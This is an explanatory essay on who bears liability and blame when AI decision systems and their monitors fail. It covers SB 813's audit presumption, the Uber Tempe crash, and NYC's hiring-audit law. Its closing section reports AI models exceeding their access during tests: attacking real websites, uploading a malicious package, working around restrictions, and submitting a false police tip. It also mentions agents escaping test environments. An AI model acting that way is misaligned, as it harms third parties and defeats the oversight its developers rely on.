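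Suppliers that take part in decisions are more exposed to liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting some candidates and advancing others to its software. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

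The theory in Mobley v. Workday allows a supplier to be sued as an employer's agent, but an employer that delegates screening is still subject to the same discrimination laws, even though Mobley chose to sue only the supplier. In the lending case, the company most like Workday is the developer of the loan program. A monitor provider that only records or reports is less like Workday because it does not accept or reject anyone. The comparison is much closer if the provider's monitor can hold or reverse a refusal. US fair lending rules define a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, which could arguably cover the provider of such a monitor. Giving a provider more power to protect applicants therefore also makes it more likely to be liable to them.

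Independent checkers can be investigated too. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The inquiry reportedly concerns safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. It does not mean METR did anything wrong, and the FTC has not said that an evaluator is responsible for what a developer's agents do.

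### Reimbursing the bank and releasing it

Applicants keep their claims against the bank even if the provider has promised to reimburse it for losses that the monitor's errors cause. That promise may cover little of what the bank has to pay. For example, if refused applicants win $3 million from the bank and the promise is capped at one year's fee of $250,000, the bank gets back at most a twelfth of what it pays.

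Courts do not always enforce such promises. In Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates (2010), a US appeals court refused to let a property company make its architect cover all its losses from apartments that allegedly broke disability discrimination laws. The court reasoned that an owner who could shift the entire cost would have less incentive to obey the law. In 2017 another appeals court let the city of Los Angeles seek money from a contractor over a similar problem, so the question is not settled. Neither case was about lending, but a court might also prevent a bank from recovering the cost of discriminatory refusals from its provider.

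A release from liability would have to apply to the applicant's own claims. The bank could ask her to sign those claims away when she applies, using the kind of "hold harmless" clause that Shneiderman wanted to rule out. But the Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract, and courts elsewhere are often unwilling to enforce a waiver of rights under discrimination law that was signed before any discrimination occurred. Otherwise, a legislature would have to grant the release. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have done this by giving certified AI systems a rebuttable presumption against liability.

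## Whether a passed audit should protect a business in court

The presumption in SB 813 was already a compromise. Under the March 2025 version of the bill, certification by a private body would have defeated an injured person's claim outright. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, the presumption was gone, and an audit was only evidence for a court to consider along with the rest. Legislative staff recorded detailed reasons for the first change but hardly any for the second. People still disagree about whether businesses should get legal protection in return for accepting outside audits.

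### How the protection shrank

In the first version, the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. If an AI system certified by one of them then injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything she alleges. The only exception would have been for intentional misconduct. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield" and told clients that a certificate could become a "strategic asset".

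The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, welcomed outside evaluation but criticised the legal defence that the bill attached to certification. The defence would have protected everyone who made or used a certified system, however careless they were. It would also have discouraged them from looking for dangers, since a business that knew of none could hardly have intended the harm. State senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under this change, businesses that only used the system would have no protection.

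The presumption stayed in SB 813 for about eight months. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that it might lead to more lawsuits and more complicated ones, at about $10,500 a day in court. The committee held the bill back on 23 May, according to Plural Policy's *SB 813*. McNerney amended the bill again on 5 January 2026. Later that month, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) described it without the presumption, although the analysis still mentions the presumption in a paragraph on costs that was left over from 2025.

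None of the committee analyses explains this second cut. The presumption may have had too little support. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because it protected developers, and the trade associations whose members stood to benefit opposed it too, mostly because they disliked the certification scheme. Dropping the presumption also addressed the objection about court costs.

Audits returned to the bill in a weaker role in July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists an amendment under which an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The only reason it gives for the amendment is feedback from interested groups. The phrase remained in the final law.

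### What California enacted

The law creates approved auditors called independent verification organizations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating them, along with procedures for suspending those that hide conflicts of interest or do poor work. No business has to hire one. Publishing the criteria is not a state endorsement of any AI system, and a business is not liable solely because it failed to meet a standard.

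A company may pay for its own assessment at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The legislature settled this very late. Analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the version of 24 August would have barred a verifier from any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Two days later, the legislature had removed the word "financial" and added the permission to accept payment. The law still requires the agency to consider whether a verifier can keep money from influencing its judgement. But the company can both choose and pay the verifier, a combination that worked badly under the old system in Gujarat.

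Verifiers must report every year on their methods and changes in their funding, but not on what their audits found. The 2025 versions would have required them to report at least the combined results.

The final version of the clause about court cases covers any action alleging that the defendant's use of AI "caused harm", whereas the 2025 versions covered only personal injury and property damage. It could therefore apply if a refused applicant sued the bank under Californian law. But the audit must follow a standard identified under the new law, and the agency may not identify any until 2028. The bank's nightly monitoring would probably not count unless it followed such a standard, although the bank could still offer its records as ordinary evidence.

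The clause also mentions only that an audit was performed, not that it was passed, so an applicant could presumably rely on an audit that the bank failed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that the standards were undefined and that voluntary audits might become a "de facto expectation". It has a point, because if most lenders have their programs audited, a court may ask why one did not, much as the court in The T.J. Hooper asked why the tugs had no radio.

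### One pedestrian under three rules

Suppose a delivery company runs pavement robots with a driving model it bought from a developer. A private body certified the model in January. One evening in June, a robot fails to stop for a pedestrian and breaks her leg, which costs her $80,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The company had recorded 14 near misses with people at dusk that spring. She sues the company and the developer for negligence. Without a special rule, she has to prove that each of them probably failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused her injury.

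Under the March 2025 version, the defendants would have had to prove only that the model caused the harm and was certified at the time. The 14 near misses might show that the company was careless, but she would have had to prove intentional misconduct, which the Judiciary Committee's analysis calls "an extremely high bar". The analysis gives a similar example, in which a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving vehicles but sends them out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The certifier might have lost its designation, but that would not have compensated anyone.

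Under the May 2025 version, the delivery company would have had no special protection, and the pedestrian could have used the near misses as evidence against it. Once the developer showed its certificate, the court would have assumed that it took reasonable care until the pedestrian produced admissible evidence that it had not. An engineer's testimony that the model often failed to detect people in poor light might well have been enough. She would then have had to persuade the jury, as in any negligence case.

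This presumption was weaker than it sounds, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove a lack of care. The main difference would have been practical, in that the plaintiff might have had to pay for an expert sooner and a certified developer could have held out for a smaller settlement. The presumption would not have helped the developer against a claim for a defective product, which in California does not depend on whether the manufacturer was careful. The affirmative defence of March 2025 would have blocked that claim as well. It is still unclear when courts will treat an AI model as a product.

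Under the law as signed, the pedestrian has to prove negligence against both defendants, and neither starts with an advantage. If the January audit followed a standard identified under the law, both can show it to the jury. She can ask whether it included tests at dusk, whether the developer has changed the model since, and who chose the auditor. A January audit of the model also reveals little about the company's decision to keep the robots running after 14 near misses. If the auditor had warned about poor light, the pedestrian would want the jury to see the report.

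Courts could probably have done all this without the new clause. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, told the Judiciary Committee in 2025 that judges and juries already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. The clause at least prevents a defendant from arguing that an audit should decide the case. If the company's duty is non-delegable, proof of its own care will not free it from liability for a contractor's negligence.

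### The case for legal protection

A voluntary audit costs money, reveals faults and creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyers may later use in court. If the business gets nothing in return, a cautious lawyer may advise against the audit, but legal protection would change that advice.

Suppose the robot developer pays $2 million a year to people its model injures, and an audit with the necessary repairs would cost $500,000 a year. With no legal protection, the audit pays for itself only if it prevents a quarter of the injuries. Using that threshold to judge whether the audit is worthwhile assumes that everyone who is hurt claims compensation. If only half do, the injuries cost $4 million, and an audit that prevented an eighth of them would save society as much as it cost. It would save the developer only $250,000, so the developer would not buy it, and some extra inducement would be justified.

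The affirmative defence, however, would have been a poor incentive. It would have saved the developer nearly all of the $2 million whether or not the audit made the robots safer, so the developer would have had good reason to buy the cheapest certificate available. A presumption that a plaintiff could overcome would have weakened that incentive, but it would also have given the developer less reason to pay for an audit.

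Protection would also make liability more predictable. A jury judges the developer's care after the accident, when the danger of driving at dusk looks obvious, so the developer cannot know beforehand how much testing the jury will consider enough. If a certificate had legal force, the developer would know in advance. Consumer lawyers reply that courts already take standards into account, but this does not really solve the problem, because a developer that followed every standard could still lose. The drawback of protection is that some people injured through the developer's carelessness would go without compensation.

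Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, argued that private verifiers could revise their standards as fast as the technology changed, and that developers would compete for their approval in a "race to the top". According to the bill's 2025 findings, a lower risk of litigation would also encourage investment.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the fullest theory of such a system, notably in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), written with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their proposal, the government sets the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw a licence.

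Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the law requires companies to submit to checks by licensed private regulators. Their theory therefore supports using such regulators, but it doesn't support giving the companies they check immunity. SB 813 adopted the private regulators but made using them voluntary, with legal protection as the incentive. After January 2026, the bill included neither a requirement to use a regulator nor legal protection for doing so. TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill, told senators that month that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

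Opponents of the shield offered two other ways to get businesses to accept audits. The Judiciary Committee's analysis suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. That could work for a developer selling to large companies that read audit reports, but pedestrians don't choose which robots they meet, and few borrowers would compare lenders' audits. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy preferred mandatory regulation, as for other products that can cause substantial harm. Businesses would then need no inducement, though somebody would still have to make sure the auditors were honest.

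### The case against it

If certificates protect businesses in court, businesses have a reason to choose the certifier most likely to pass them. The Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted a race to the bottom, in which certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. It also found the state's supervision weak, because the attorney general had to designate at least one certifier and could not alter its plan, and certifiers would have audited their own independence. Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, thought only a handful of organisations were qualified. With so few, developers would have had less chance to shop around, but the attorney general might have been reluctant to close any of them down.

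The bill's defenders could answer that a lenient certifier would risk its whole business, because the attorney general could revoke its designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. Suppose a certifier has 200 clients who each pay $100,000 a year, for a total of $20 million. Approving one more doubtful system brings in another $100,000, but the expected loss is greater than that if the approval adds more than half a percentage point to the risk of losing a year's income. The threat of revocation could therefore be a strong deterrent, but only if the attorney general noticed bad certificates and acted on them. The committee's staff doubted that the office had the capacity to do so.

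Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, warn that even if nobody lies, an audit without clear standards may give false assurance and so help to excuse the conduct it should have exposed. They call this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. An audit that tested the delivery robots only in daylight would be an example. It would mislead some customers if used as publicity, and would also have defeated the injured pedestrian's claim if the law had treated it as an affirmative defence. Goodman and Trehu do not oppose audits, but want the rules to specify who performs them, what they cover, and why and how they are done.

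Supporters of a presumption can reply that the pedestrian could have overcome it by exposing the missing tests, provided she could afford an expert and obtain the audit report. Someone with a $5,000 loss would probably have given up. Plaintiffs in ordinary lawsuits face this problem too, but a presumption would have made it worse because the pedestrian would have needed the expert just to get started.

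The weight an audit deserves seems to depend mainly on who chose the auditor. If an independent body assigned the auditor and someone else rechecked a sample of the work, as in Gujarat's reformed system, there would be a reasonable case for a presumption in the business's favor. California's law lets the company choose and pay the auditor, so it is right to let the court judge the audit's value.

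### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings are an earlier case of private certificates gaining legal force on a very large scale. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. American regulators began writing these grades into their rules in the 1930s, and in 1975 the SEC began recognising particular agencies for the purpose. A high grade let a stockbroker hold less capital against a bond, and let some funds buy bonds that were otherwise off limits. Meanwhile, the agencies had begun charging bond issuers instead of investors, so an issuer could choose and pay the agency whose grade gave it access to the market.

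The results were disastrous for mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2008 crisis, found that 83% of those given Moody's top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Competition does not seem to have helped. Becker and Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders, the leaders' corporate bond grades rose and became worse at predicting default.

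This counts against the view that competition will raise certifiers' standards. Hadfield and Clark's proposal addresses the problem by letting a private regulator keep its licence only if it met the government's targets, whereas the agencies' recognition did not depend on accurate grades. SB 813 never included such targets, and its 2025 versions let each certifier propose its own approach to measuring risk.

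Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required regulators to remove ratings from their rules. It also repealed an exemption, so the agencies could be held liable as experts when issuers included their ratings in the documents used to sell bonds. The agencies promptly refused to let issuers include them. Some bond sales could not go ahead without the ratings, so the SEC's staff allowed issuers to leave them out. This episode suggests that certifiers may withdraw rather than become stricter if they are made liable for their mistakes.

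Some differences between credit ratings and AI audits make legal protection for AI look worse. A high rating allowed investors to buy a bond but did not protect an issuer that had defrauded them, whereas the affirmative defence in SB 813 would have taken away the victim's claim. Most buyers of mortgage securities were professional investors who could have examined the loans or bought something else, a choice that a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car does not have.

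Other differences are more reassuring. Mortgage ratings looked accurate for years, until house prices fell across the country and the losses came all at once. Robots have accidents from their first day on the street, so a lenient certifier's mistakes should show up sooner, unless an update introduces the same fault into a whole fleet. This is less reassuring for loans, because wrongful refusals are hard to see. California's final law also gives audits far less legal force than ratings had, so the history of ratings is a better argument against the 2025 versions than against the law that passed.

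### Other states and Congress

Most of the other American measures require or encourage outside checks without offering protection in return. Illinois's SB 315 would make AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an independent auditor every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that by July 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed the bill and Governor Pritzker had signalled he would sign it. The committee's summary of the bill mentions no defence for developers that pass the audit. TechNet told the committee about a proposal for independent verification organizations in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot programme in Connecticut under SB 5. Virginia ordered a study in 2026.

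A federal proposal would use audits to help penalise developers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. Congress had not enacted the proposal by early December 2026.

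Texas has gone further towards protecting businesses that check their own systems. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a business can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through its own testing or in certain other ways. The tester does not have to be independent. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so this protection would not stop an injured pedestrian or a rejected loan applicant from suing under other laws.

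## Who bears the consequences in practice

The law may hold a bank responsible for its lending without settling who ends up paying, who is blamed and who faces punishment. Few failures of outside monitors for AI systems are well documented. The nearest cases involve a car maker's automatic brakes, people who had to supervise a program, and outside firms that audited one. The kind of overseer matters because a court can convict a person but not a program.

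### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's records.

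Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not correctly predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator until the delay ended. At that point it planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

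The car also had Volvo's own safety system, which could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake automatically. Volvo had let Uber set up the cars so that this system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

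Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the NTSB also concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warnings and braking available during automated driving, so the incompatibility was evidently not permanent.

Volvo's system was close to a third-party blocking monitor, since another company had built it and it could stop the car without the driver's consent. But Volvo had designed it to catch human drivers' mistakes, and Uber controlled whether it ran. The system was off that night, so the case cannot show who would have been blamed if a working monitor had failed. It does show how easily a deployer can lose the benefit of a monitor that it is free to switch off. The NTSB found that Uber had decided to turn the system off, and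 its probable cause statement does not mention Volvo.

With Volvo's system off, the operator was the only overseer left. According to records, her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

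Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, yet investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's chairman, quoted in FenderBender's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019), called the failures of both the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" at Uber.

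Only the operator, who was the overseer, faced criminal charges. In March 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide, but the operator pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber, the deployer, paid at least some of the cost through a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family, reached less than two weeks after the crash.

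This looks like a moral crumple zone, although the operator had more control than that term suggests, since she could have braked and was breaking a rule she knew. The case is good evidence that a human overseer can be blamed even when investigators find serious faults in the company that employs her. It is much weaker evidence about monitors. If Volvo's system had been on and missed Herzberg, nobody could have prosecuted it, and any claim would have had to be against Volvo or Uber. At the bank, the employee who reviews the monitor's alarms is in the operator's position.

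### How people divide blame

Experiments, unlike real accidents, can vary the overseer while keeping the harm the same. Awad, Levine, Rahwan and colleagues did this in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. One drove, and the other watched and could step in. Either could be a person or a machine.

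When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. In other versions, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the overseer failed to intervene, the equivalent of a monitor missing a violation. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation. If people judge banks the same way, they may blame a loan officer who overlooks a wrongful refusal more than a monitoring algorithm that also overlooks it.

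A later experiment had an automatic second checker and a human defendant. In a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, an AI system had examined the same scan. The shares who sided with the patient against the radiologist were roughly as follows:

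| What the AI system did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody used AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so a second checker that missed the same problem gave the radiologist little or no detectable protection. A checker that found the problem made the radiologist's position considerably worse. Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the brain bleed case, the 73% figure fell to about 49% when they learned how many of the system's alarms were false.

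The result fits the lesson of Knight Capital's unread e-mails and suggests that a bank should record its monitor's false alarms as well as its true ones. If jurors knew that 69% of the alarms in an ordinary month were false, they might forgive a reviewer for dismissing a real one. But the jurors in the study read a short written case and did not deliberate. They also judged only the radiologist, so their answers do not show how much they would have blamed the company that made the AI.

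Neither experiment included an independent company that had promised to watch the system. Such a company might attract blame that a machine does not, because people can accuse it of greed or carelessness. It might also make the deployer look more responsible for having hired it. The experiments give no reason to assume these two effects would cancel out.

### Policies that rely on human overseers

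Governments often answer objections to an algorithm by promising that a person will oversee it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

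Green first concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. London police officers using live face recognition, for example, judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges do overrule programs that assess defendants, but often to detain people the programs recommended releasing. Explaining how an algorithm works does not reliably help, and can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

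Little of this evidence applies to a machine overseer. A monitor does not defer to the loan program unless somebody designs it to, and the bank can measure many of the monitor's weaknesses by planting errors before relying on it. But if the monitor passes its alarms to staff, Green's conclusion applies to them. A blocking monitor can avoid this by acting alone, but designers may then weaken it to prevent false alarms, as Uber did with its one-second delay.

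The second conclusion is that promises of oversight legitimise bad algorithms. They give the public a false sense of security and move accountability from the leaders who chose the system to the frontline staff who operate it. The Wisconsin ruling, mentioned earlier as a way to avoid laundering, let judges use a program's risk score if other factors supported the sentence. Green criticises this ruling. If the score may only confirm a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, there is no reason to use it. If it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to influence the judge, whose discretion is then a poor safeguard against its errors.

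The argument about false security applies almost unchanged to machine overseers. It holds whenever the overseer is weaker than people believe, and "an independent AI monitors every decision" may well sound more reassuring than "a loan officer looks at some of them". A regulator that tolerated a doubtful loan program because an AI monitored it would repeat the mistake Green describes.

Accountability is harder to move onto a machine. Green's main example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a face recognition system matched him to a crime. The three companies behind the technology all blamed the people who used it. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigators, and said the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had chosen to use a system that, by his own estimate, was wrong 96% of the time. In 2024 the city agreed to pay the man $300,000.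 As in Tempe, individuals close to the event took much of the blame, while the organisation that had deployed the system paid.

If the overseer in Detroit had been a monitoring algorithm, the department could not have disciplined it, and the chief would have had to blame the company that supplied it, the staff who read its alarms, or the decision to buy it. A supplier may be a convenient target, but it can use its lawyers and the contract to dispute the blame. A deployer is therefore less likely to succeed in shifting blame to it, though this is only a prediction. Green's survey covers the content of policies and gives examples of blame being shifted, but does not measure how often this happens.

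Green also argues that if officials do not trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. That is good advice for a system that is usually wrong, but it is less convincing for one that is wrong in 1% of cases, like the bank's program. A second check might be a sensible precaution there, and the NTSB criticised Uber for removing a safeguard. Green's remedy would still let an agency adopt a program with human oversight if the agency published evidence that the oversight worked and the public could review and approve the plan. A similar rule for the bank would require it to publish its monitor's missed-violation rate before using the monitor to reassure applicants.

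### Outside auditors in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is a large-scale test of outside auditing. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent auditor to check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. They must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as the bank's monitor, but an employer may keep using a tool whose ratio is below 0.8.

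For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time had posted 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The evidence does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

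An employer with no report on its website may therefore have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report where hardly anyone would find it. A notice missing from the website may have been e-mailed to applicants. Most troubling, the employer may have an audit and be withholding it. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them.

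The published results fit that account. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. It did not reply when the researchers asked why, and may simply have stopped using the tool.

*Null Compliance* explains why silence could be cheaper for employers than publishing an audit. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with bad results might help the plaintiffs. No federal rule protects employers from that risk. An outside auditor therefore does not relieve the employer of responsibility, and may increase its legal exposure by finding a problem. The law also places its duties on employers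 alone, though most lease their tools from vendors that hold the model and training data. The vendors could be better placed to fix a biased tool, but this law does not penalise them if they don't.

Job applicants bear the remaining consequences. Other discrimination laws still apply, but applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144 and depend on the city to enforce it. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems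 in the same audits.

In this case, outside firms did the overseeing, and people at an agency checked the firms' published work. Neither put much pressure on employers in the law's first two years. But the agency was itself held to account, since it agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures for complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

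Enforcement may now become stricter. The agency has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since early 2026, and it also has more money and staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy emphasises existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* also orders research on how such tools affect employees.

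More inspectors would help with employers that admit the law covers them. They would help less with employers that have decided their own tools are exempt, unless the agency examines how those employers make decisions. A bank could exploit a similar gap if a monitoring law applied only to programs that "substantially" determine who gets a loan.

### Claude on real websites

AI developers have recently had to explain failures that occurred despite several kinds of oversight. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that some of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the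 same partner had built all the evaluations involved, and that Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

Anthropic could therefore point to a partner's involvement and to a model acting on false information, but it disclosed the incidents itself and says it notified everyone affected. Its later analysis also weakened the excuse. When Anthropic edited one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its targets were real, the model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but attacked anyway. The partner had built tests, not a monitor, but the case suggests that people may still look to the developer for an explanation when an outside contractor makes a mistake.

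A second disclosure, on 9 October 2026, concerned unintended actions during evaluations and Anthropic's own use of its models. Claude had acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

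Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It bore the criticism and the inconvenience because it both developed and ran the model. It was also responsible for the slow oversight, so it had no monitoring provider to share the blame with. The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and METR may lead to further consequences for some of them.

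Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn that calling a failure "autonomous behavior" can seem to explain it without identifying anyone responsible. Neither Anthropic nor the police treated the model as responsible for the tip. People had given it a task and internet access, and it took two months for others to notice the result.

The complaint about the delay is probably the most relevant part for the bank. The police objected to how long Anthropic took to find and report the mistake, even though the tip had apparently done little damage. They would presumably have complained to Anthropic just as much if an outside firm it had hired to check the model's activity had been equally slow. A refused applicant may suffer more from a delay, because someone else can buy the house she wanted in the meantime. If the bank's monitoring provider reports only once a quarter, she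 could wait longer than the Philadelphia police did.
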